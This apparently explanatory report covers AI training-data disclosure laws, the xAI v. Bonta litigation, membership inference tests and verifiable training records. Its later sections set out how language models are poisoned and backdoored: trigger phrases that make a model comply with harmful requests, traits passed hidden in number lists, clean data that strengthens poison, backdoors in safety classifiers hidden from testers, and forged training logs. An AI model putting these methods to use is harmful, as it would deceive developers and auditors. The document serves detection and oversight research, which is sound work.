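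Her question needs level 2a, *membership access*, in which the author submits a text and the developer says whether the training data contains it. The answer depends on what counts as a match. The famous first sentence of her novel could match only because a review in the data quoted it, and the whole book might fail to match only because the developer's copy came from a badly converted PDF. Several long passages from the middle of the book, with some tolerance for errors, would make a better test.

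At level 2b the developer releases part of the data, which would serve the author worse than a yes or no. If the developer published a random 1% of its documents and her novel was in the full dataset once, the sample would have a 1% chance of including it. Its absence from the sample would be almost no evidence that the developer had left it out of the full dataset.

Level 2c is access to the full dataset, as with Olmo 3, so she could search it as she liked. But a company that published its whole dataset would also release every other author's book in it and any personal information its filters had missed. The answer to a single query would be enough for her purpose and would expose much less.

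AB 2013 and the EU's summary require disclosure only at the lower levels, 1a and 1b. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a policy's purpose and the disclosures it requires the *specification gap*. The gap is clearest in the EU, where the law's stated purpose is to help people like the author enforce their rights. Shen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Transparency Index, make the same criticism of the index, which lets people compare companies but leaves unclear what each indicator should achieve.

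Even if the law did give the author a yes or no, she would run into the *enforcement gap*, the difference between what companies must disclose and what they can be made to disclose accurately. A developer would face no consequences for a false "no" unless someone could detect it, and outsiders have only imperfect technical tests for that. Courts have stronger powers but face the same difficulty. In a copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues, over a span of 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine. He could order Meta to look again, which the author has no power to do.

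The third gap is the *impact gap*, between a disclosure and any real change in what developers do or the public understands. Shen and colleagues draw on research into other mandatory disclosures, which found that most people neither understand nor use the flood of information. The author is unusually motivated and would read the disclosure closely, but a truthful "yes" would not change her novel's influence on the weights. To get paid, she would still need a legal claim and the money to pursue it. Such claims can lead to large payouts. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

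Shen and colleagues see two ways to narrow the specification gap. Lawmakers can require more disclosure, or researchers can find ways to verify a claim about the data without revealing much of it. OpenAI has opposed the first. In December 2025 its lawyer Mark Gray told a California legislative panel that developers should not have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He argued that AI companies were already collaborating more with copyright holders, but this offers little reassurance to authors who have no deal.

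### The developers' case for secrecy

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has given the fullest public statement of the developers' position. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shortly before AB 2013 took effect. In January 2026 it asked a federal court to block the law while the case went on. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

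The first is about trade secrets. Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner tries to keep it secret. xAI argues that its choice of sources meets this test. For example, it says, every developer training on legal texts will think of court websites, but some may overlook a less obvious source, and a developer that finds one will have a better model until its competitors learn about it. xAI makes similar claims about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without compensation. xAI concludes that California cannot make it publish this information without paying for it.

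xAI's second argument is that AB 2013 is *compelled speech* that violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. xAI wanted the court to apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. It also argued that consumers care how well a model performs, that only competitors would study its datasets, and that the law would therefore fail any test.

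xAI also called the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or specify how much detail a "high-level" summary needs, so a cautious developer would have to reveal too much to be safe.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract because xAI had described categories of information that could be secret but had not identified its own secrets specifically enough. A company therefore has to describe a secret in order to protect it, though courts can receive such descriptions under seal.

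On speech, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial information, like facts about a product, and applied a milder test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use the information, since someone might reasonably want to know whether a model's training included medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood, and that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use. On vagueness, he noted that a precise list follows the vague phrase, and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

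xAI's trade-secret argument is much better for some of the twelve topics than for others. A list of unusual sources, or the proportions in which a developer mixes them, could save a rival months of experiments. It is hard to see what a rival would gain from learning that xAI had collected more than 10 trillion tokens, or that some of them were under copyright. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose main product is its model.

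The argument also doesn't rule out disclosure to someone other than the public. A regulator or a court could see the secret material instead, as in the Austrian credit case, but AB 2013 doesn't provide for this. Telling an author, yes or no, whether a developer trained on their work would also reveal little, provided that the developer let people ask only about their own works. Otherwise, a competitor could submit a million titles and reconstruct the list of sources.

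Copyright liability gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. A company that names a pirate library in its summary gives evidence to every author whose book is in it. Not wanting to be caught is a weak argument against disclosure, but developers who believe their use of copyrighted works is lawful have a stronger one. While courts are still deciding the question, being open invites expensive lawsuits that a rival can avoid by revealing less. A legal duty that applied equally to all developers would remove part of that disadvantage.

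xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief of May 2026 it argued that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took the state's side. Its brief, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public can know about these systems and that the law places no undue burden on xAI's speech.

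The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The judges are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will stay open. Even if California won completely, the author would not get her answer, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. She would have to look for traces of her novel in the model itself.

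## Can outsiders check which data a model was trained on?

Outsiders can test a model for traces of a text. These tests can work on large collections, but they don't reliably show whether a developer used one particular document. They also can't show that a developer used nothing beyond what it disclosed. To prove that, the developer has to keep a record during training that others can check.

Suppose a developer publishes what it calls a complete list of its training data. An auditor then has to check that the developer used the items on the list and that it used nothing else. Shen and colleagues call these questions of *precision* and *recall*. To check precision, the auditor can take items from the list and look for their traces in the model. To check recall, the auditor would have to test every text missing from the list, including texts nobody has thought of. A regulator who wants to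 know whether a developer used any pirated books doesn't know which books to test, unlike the author who wonders about her 2015 novel.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so showing that a person's record was in the data would reveal that they had stayed in a hospital. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because they began as a threat to privacy.

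The simplest test uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. If three tokens from the novel get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or about 1.53. Training on the passage might raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which lowers the loss to 1.11. The tester picks a cut-off and concludes that the developer trained the model on any text with a loss below it. She needs each token's probability, which she can get if the weights are public or the company's interface returns the probabilities.

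A low loss doesn't prove that a model trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model will have a low loss on a standard rental contract even if it never trained on it, and may have a high loss on an experimental poem that was in its training data. One correction, called zlib after a compression program, divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, since predictable text compresses well.

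A better correction uses *reference models*, which the tester trains herself, some with the text and some without. She then checks whether the suspect model's loss on the text is more like the losses of the models trained on it or of those trained without it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this works using over 4,000 trained models, with 128 reference models for each main test. It reports the *AUC*, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

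The AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that saw each text once, from 10 million to 1 billion weights. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. Repeating the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. These results apply to testers who know the pool of data and can afford to train 128 models, and nobody outside a large company could do the same for GPT-6 Astra.

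### Error rates in fair comparisons

Some earlier tests seemed to do much better because researchers had compared texts from different periods. In a popular benchmark, the "used" texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the "unused" ones dated from after 2023. Debeshee Das and colleagues built a simple classifier that learned to tell the old articles from the new ones based only on which words they contained, without using the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier identified 94.7% of the used articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, and that it beat the best published test on that benchmark.

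Wang and colleagues removed this difference by using checkpoints from the middle of training. The developers of the Pythia models had shuffled the training data, so the texts used before a checkpoint were of the same kind as those used after it. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six well-known tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results with 18 tests on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights. They matched used and unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, and no newer test did better than the old zlib correction. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on purpose-built maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. When they undid the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. A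 poorly matched comparison can therefore hide that a text was used or falsely suggest that it was.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, replacing some of the original text with 7,814 extra documents. They chose each document at random from a pair of similar length and difficulty from the same source. Their reference model was from Ai2's own run, which used the same data in the same order everywhere else. Someone investigating a commercial model would not have such a closely matched reference.

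With a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test identified 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once. A refined version identified 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate cut-off for each source. The test identified most documents only after the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. This may help a novelist whose book has been widely copied, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

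A false-positive rate of 1% sounds reassuring, but how many accusations are wrong also depends on how many texts the developer used. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 documents and a developer trained on 100 of them. A test with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives:

100 × 0.10 = 10 correct hits

9,900 × 0.01 = 99 false alarms

Only 10 of the 109 flagged documents, about 9%, were in the training data. If the developer had used 5,000 of the 10,000, the same test would give 500 correct hits and 50 false alarms, and about 91% of the flags would be right. The tester can't tell from a flag which case she is in, because she is still trying to find out how many documents the developer used.

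Large collections are easier to test because weak evidence from each document adds up. With their near-perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a reference model that anyone can download, they needed 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a much better chance of detecting that its work was used than a novelist with one book, provided it can find matching articles that the developer didn't use.

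That condition is hard to do without. In the experiment, the model got better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was larger than the average gap between the inserted papers and their partners. Someone who measured only the improvement would have accused the developer of training on papers it had left out.

### Why a judge might not be convinced

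*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests can't give convincing evidence about a company's model. A novelist would have to show a judge that her test result would be very unlikely if the developer hadn't used her novel. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the novel in its training data. She can't train that model, so she needs a control group, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each of the usual ones.

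Texts written after the model's training differ from older ones in topic and style, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed. Researchers can select new texts that resemble the old ones, but Zhang and colleagues think the resulting test has little power and applies to few cases. The author could also compare the novel with her unpublished drafts. But once the novel is published, reviewers quote its sentences online and fans discuss them, so a model could predict the final version better than the drafts without having trained on the book.

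In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests that flag a training item often also flag similar items that were not in the training data. They describe a court scenario in which the accused company discredits the auditor by running the auditor's own test on such items.

Some researchers have tried to limit the share of false accusations among the flagged texts, which was 91% in the archive example. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a method that statisticians use when they test many hypotheses at once. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) scores each text by how well it fits the pattern of texts known to be outside the training data. These methods address the high share of false accusations, but a method that learns from texts known to be outside the training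 data still needs them to resemble the disputed texts. The limit also applies to the flagged texts as a group, so it doesn't show the author how likely a flag on one particular book is to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that avoids the missing control group. A news site could put a random nine-digit number in each article before publishing it. Later it would ask how well the model predicts that number compared with all the others it might have drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has no special status, so

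chance of a false alarm ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of possible numbers and *k* is the rank that counts as a hit. With a billion possible numbers, finding the real one among the model's top 1,000 has a chance of at most one in a million. The random draw supplies the control group. Hidden statistical patterns in the text, called *watermarks*, work on the same principle. But the publisher has to add these marks in advance, and the software that extracts text from web pages may cut them out. The mark may also leave too faint a trace if the model saw it once.

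The author's best hope is *extraction*, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage. If it reproduces a page from the middle of her novel word for word, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, although the developer may have found that page on someone else's website. If the model doesn't reproduce a passage, she learns little, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, as Shen and colleagues point out.

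### Recording the training run

The claim that a developer used nothing else calls for a different kind of evidence. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof of learning*, in which the developer records the training run and someone else repeats parts of it. Later systems differ in the details but mostly follow these steps:

1. The developer computes a *hash* of each batch of training data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the hash. By handing over the hashes, the developer commits to the data without revealing it.
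2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, including the optimiser's state (running figures that the training algorithm uses to size its corrections), and commits to these in the same way.
3. Once the developer can no longer change the record, someone draws some of the updates at random.
4. For each one, the checker loads the checkpoint from before the update, trains on the declared batch and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

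In the toy credit model with two weights, training on the declared borrower moved *w*₁ from 0.50 to 0.52. If *w*₁ is 0.53 in the developer's next checkpoint, something other than that borrower went into the update. The checker doesn't have to guess what it was, so a replay can expose unlisted data that no one would have thought to run a membership test for.

Honest replays don't match perfectly either, because computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so a checker has to allow for small differences, and a cheat can try to stay within that allowance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far honest replays drift apart on different hardware and rejects anything beyond that. It compares the corrections that the training algorithm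 computes rather than the finished weights, where a deviation can be harder to see. The system caught every attack tested, including one designed to stay within the limits, but the paper does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state.

Checking every update would cost as much as training the model again. If a checker replays each update with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a forged update, then the chance of catching a developer who forged *k* updates is

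1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01, this gives:

| Forged updates | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 250 | 91.9% |

Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating but are unlikely to catch a single added book. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one update covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the author's 130,000-token novel would fit into one update. A developer who secretly added it there would face a 1% risk of being caught. A thousand novels of that length, packed tightly, would fill 62 updates and raise the risk to about 46%.

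The choice of which training steps to check has to be unpredictable, or the developer can behave honestly only on the steps it expects to be checked. Jia and colleagues' original method concentrated on the largest updates, while *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for outsourced fine-tuning, uses measurements from the run to spread its checks. Logs can also be fake from the start. In *SciCheck* (2026), Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues cite later work in which researchers constructed proof-of-learning records that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the general point that an intact, replayable log does not establish that the claimed training procedure produced it.

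### Training Witnesses

The most practical version for language models so far is probably the one Liu and Sharma (2026) describe in *Training Witnesses*. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When it replayed 1% of updates on the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

After every update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers and stores a hash of those, because saving a full checkpoint each time would be too slow. Each entry in the record also contains a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can remove or replace an update later without breaking the chain. The system also measures the size of the training program, because a developer could otherwise hide data inside the code.

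The record also contains hashes of every short run of tokens in the training data. The author could compute the same hashes for her novel and look for matches, without the developer showing her any other text. If the certificate is valid and nothing matches, she has evidence that the developer did not use the book, which no membership test can give her. But changing one token changes every hash that covers it, so the search could miss a paraphrase, a translation or a badly scanned copy.

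Liu and Sharma prove that honest training always passes and that the chance of passing falls as the number of forged updates grows. How fast it falls depends on the kind of forgery. Training on undeclared data in the ordinary way would normally disturb the optimiser's state, which a replay compares in full, so the simple formula above is a fair guide for that case. The proof gives a much weaker guarantee against someone who directly edits a few hundred weights in a way that keeps the stored fingerprint the same. A replay checks only one randomly chosen weight exactly, and in a model with 2 billion weights, that weight would nearly always be one the cheat hadn't edited. In experiments on a 100-million-weight model, the fingerprint caught the attempts to change the model's behaviour this way, and the edits it missed barely affected the output. These results are encouraging, but they cover only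 the attacks that were tried.

The certificate also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the checker has the model's complete starting state. For a model trained from scratch, this is a set of random numbers, but for a fine-tuned model it is a model someone else has already trained, and the certificate doesn't cover the data behind that model. The second applies to the fast version of the system, which relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or copy this program. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a false certificate, and it did not succeed in eight hours. However, they did not commission a full security audit, and a company trying to avoid a billion-dollar lawsuit could try for much longer.

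No one has used the system at the scale of a leading model, either. Liu and Sharma measured its overhead on 100 million tokens of training, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens.

### What a mathematical proof would cost

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine. It lets a checker verify mathematically that someone did a computation correctly without seeing the private inputs, which here are the data and the weights. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for training a deep neural network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training procedure does not stay secret, because the checker's software has to encode it. Companies that regard their procedure as a trade secret may object.

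The main obstacle is the computing time needed to prove each training update. Liu and Sharma report that zkDL takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, 1/200 the size of their largest model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that proving each update takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds when only a small add-on to the model changes. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take 47 to 87 hours to prove. Checking the finished proof takes less than 0.2 seconds, so the developer does nearly all the computing.

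| System | Tested on | Cost | What a checker has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciCheck | Networks of 100,000–500,000 weights | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | The scientist who repeats the training |
| OVIG | Language and image models | 14.3% more computation on the language model Qwen3 | Most of the auditing committee, and honest measurement of normal drift |
| Training Witnesses | Language models of up to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The signing program on the developer's machine |
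| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Small add-ons to language models | 16.8–31.2 seconds of proving per update | The cryptography and its implementation |

Other proofs take less computation, but some of them don't show which data a model was trained on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that requires an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of updates. It certifies that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. A buyer might find that useful, but the author couldn't use it to check whether the model was trained on her novel.

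### Signed lists of ingredients

A simpler approach is to have someone other than the developer run the training and sign for what went in. Software companies already use *bills of materials*, which list the components of a program. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that produces such a list for AI models. A customer uploads a dataset, a model and the settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the result, so anyone can detect later changes to the files.

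This is stronger evidence than a model card, which the developer writes and nobody has to check. With AIBoMGen, though, the checker has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. Other systems run the training inside a protected area of a chip so that the hardware certifies it, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from such areas.

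Customers can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the list, and the prototype handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images. The developer of a large language model, who may change the training code every week, would find these limits very restrictive.

### An accurate record of bad data

All of these records identify the data that went into a model, but they don't show whether the data were any good. A certificate could establish that the exact words of the newspaper article about house prices went into a particular update, but not that the reporter had agreed to this. The developer could add a licence to the record, but might well copy it from a website, where licence listings are often too permissive.

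A hash also doesn't show whether the data is accurate. It identifies the uncorrected version of the article as reliably as the corrected one. Synthetic text would also get a valid hash, even if people knew little about the training data of the model that wrote it.

A developer could also have trained an image generator on LAION-5B, committed to every file and passed every replay while the illegal images were still in the data. If someone plants a misleading page on the web before the crawler arrives, an honest developer will record it, train on it and receive a valid certificate.

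## Can tampering with training data be detected?

Inspectors can detect some tampering, but researchers have developed methods that leave nothing suspicious in the data and don't show up in ordinary tests of the model. *Data poisoning* means placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The aim is often to create a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present.

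Several people could have tampered with the model in Ana's case. A stranger could have put pages on the web before the crawler arrived, and a contractor who wrote fine-tuning examples could have secretly added a few extra. The company that trained the model could have tampered with almost any part of the process.

An inspector can look for tampering in the data, the training run or the finished model. In the data, the poisoned examples are mixed in with a vast number of harmless ones. A certified record of the training run can expose undeclared data, but not poisoned examples in the declared data. The finished model contains the unwanted behaviour, but an inspector who doesn't know what triggers it may never see it.

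### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because 0.1% of a large corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data.

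The team tested a behaviour that is easy to measure. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create this backdoor, while 100 were not. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest models as in the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was

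250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about as much text as three novels.

The team also tested behaviours other than producing gibberish. They trained one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

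These experiments don't show that anyone with 250 web pages can take over a leading model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the team didn't try to plant anything as subtle as a preference for certain loan applicants. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which might well remove pages of gibberish. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, so poison introduced early in training may partly lose its effect.

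### Why reading the data can fail

Nobody can read a whole corpus, and a random sample is unlikely to include poisoned documents. If the documents in the 260-billion-token corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance (10,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000) of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

Developers use other models to screen the data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, showed that data can pass a screen similar to the company's own and still make a small research model *misaligned*, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend. Attackers can also tamper with the screening model, because it too learned from examples. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of what it takes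 to plant a backdoor in one of its safety classifiers through fine-tuning data and hide it from testers who see only the classifier's answers.

Sometimes the training data contains no bad example to find. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about people, for example about fairness at work. Depending on the model, 0.6–3.4% of the answers were misaligned before fine-tuning and 29.2–51.1% afterwards. The models had learned to choose by sex and also did so when asked about people, where it amounted to discrimination.

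The change barely showed up in general safety tests. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably help. Adding examples of good answers about the affected subject did help, but a developer would have to suspect the problem to know which examples to add. Bakman and colleagues weren't studying attackers, and the same problem could arise by accident. An attacker who used the method would be very hard to accuse, because every training example would be defensible.

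### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They told a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A program removed everything that did not fit a strict number format. After they fine-tuned the student on the filtered lists, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

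The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning also became misaligned, although the team had kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached correct answers. Language models asked to look for the hidden traits in the data could not reliably find them, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples.

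The trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. The trait also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If the two models start with identical weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output, on any subject, moves the student towards the teacher. Roughly, each weight has the same function in both models, so a correction that makes the student's number lists more like the teacher's also transfers some of the teacher's other traits. In a model with different starting weights, the same weight has a different function. The theorem covers only a single step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so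 it does not predict how strongly a trait will transfer.

The condition rules out an attacker who knows nothing about the target model, but many ordinary cases meet it. Developers often fine-tune new models on data from a closely related model, and anyone can download an open model and use it as a teacher. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the chosen traits were simple and that nobody yet knows how more complex ones would be passed on. However, the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* mentions a later poisoning method of this kind that worked across different base models and survived both filtering and complete paraphrasing.

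### Clean data that strengthens a poison

An inspector who can't see anything wrong with suspicious data could fine-tune a small model on it and check how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss tampering.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't. The longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced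 no German.

The effect also appeared without a teacher. One experiment used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book as the poison. Training on them can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. Another experiment used answers that game the grading of a task, each paired with an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes add such instructions in the hope that the model will cheat only when told to.

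| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistakes other digits for a 7 (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the most worrying but also the weakest. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, and the mixture roughly doubled that rate.

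Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is

tendency = 3*a* + *b*

where 3*a* is the contribution of the number task and *b* that of the name Michael. The task gets the factor of 3 because it takes up much more of the prompt than one name does. In the poisoned examples the task and the name always occur together, and the tendency should be 1. Many values of *a* and *b* would fit. Training tends to prefer small weights, and the smallest pair is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The task therefore gets 0.9 of the credit and the name 0.1. When Michael later asks for a short story, the task is absent and the tendency is only 0.1.

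The clean examples contain the task without the name, and the tendency to respond in German should be 0 on them. This means *a* must be 0, so *b* has to be 1, and the name alone is enough to make the model respond in German.

The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work. Unrelated instructions did not produce the backdoor on their own, and removing the name from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect. Clean data was not always necessary, since a different model learned German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. But developers normally mix data from many sources, often including similar tasks. Two datasets that each seem harmless can create a backdoor together, so an inspector has to test the whole mixture.

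### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Another way to examine an example is to ignore its content and measure what it would do to the weights. In the toy credit model, training on the past borrower changed the two weights by 0.02 and 0.015. Suppose that training on a harmful answer would change them by 0.03 and 0.01. An inspector can multiply the changes weight by weight and add up the results:

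0.02 × 0.03 + 0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00075

A positive number means the borrower's example pushes the model in a similar direction to the harmful answer, and a negative number means it pushes the other way. This is a form of *training-data attribution*, which estimates which training examples contributed to a given behaviour. Doing this for billions of weights and a million examples used to be impractical. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compresses the changes and computes them only for the last few layers of the network. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors.

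Researchers tested the method on two models that others had made misaligned by fine-tuning them on insecure code. Such models also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The team compared the insecure code and closely matched secure code with those harmful answers to see whether the insecure code would score higher. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model, which is good, but 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is not much better than guessing. For the Qwen model, the harmless example got the higher score in about four out of ten random pairs, so the score would be a poor reason to accuse whoever supplied an example.

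The method may be more useful for cleaning data than for finding culprits. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and trained several models on the rest. An automated attack that tricks models into answering harmful requests then succeeded up to 22% less often, and the models kept most of their abilities. Using a language model to choose which examples to remove worked less well. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few human readers would have suspected.

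But 20% of the dataset is nearly 188,000 examples, and many of them were probably harmless. The inspector also needs samples of the harmful behaviour to compare the examples with. Someone who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no such samples.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a dataset whether a model would misbehave after training on it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and turned the results into more than 5,000 forecasting questions.

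Leading language models did badly when the team simply asked them for a forecast, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The team's own forecaster reached 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen before. It uses an AI agent to search the dataset for harmful patterns, and a model then rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns push towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour is in general and how prone the target model was to it before training.

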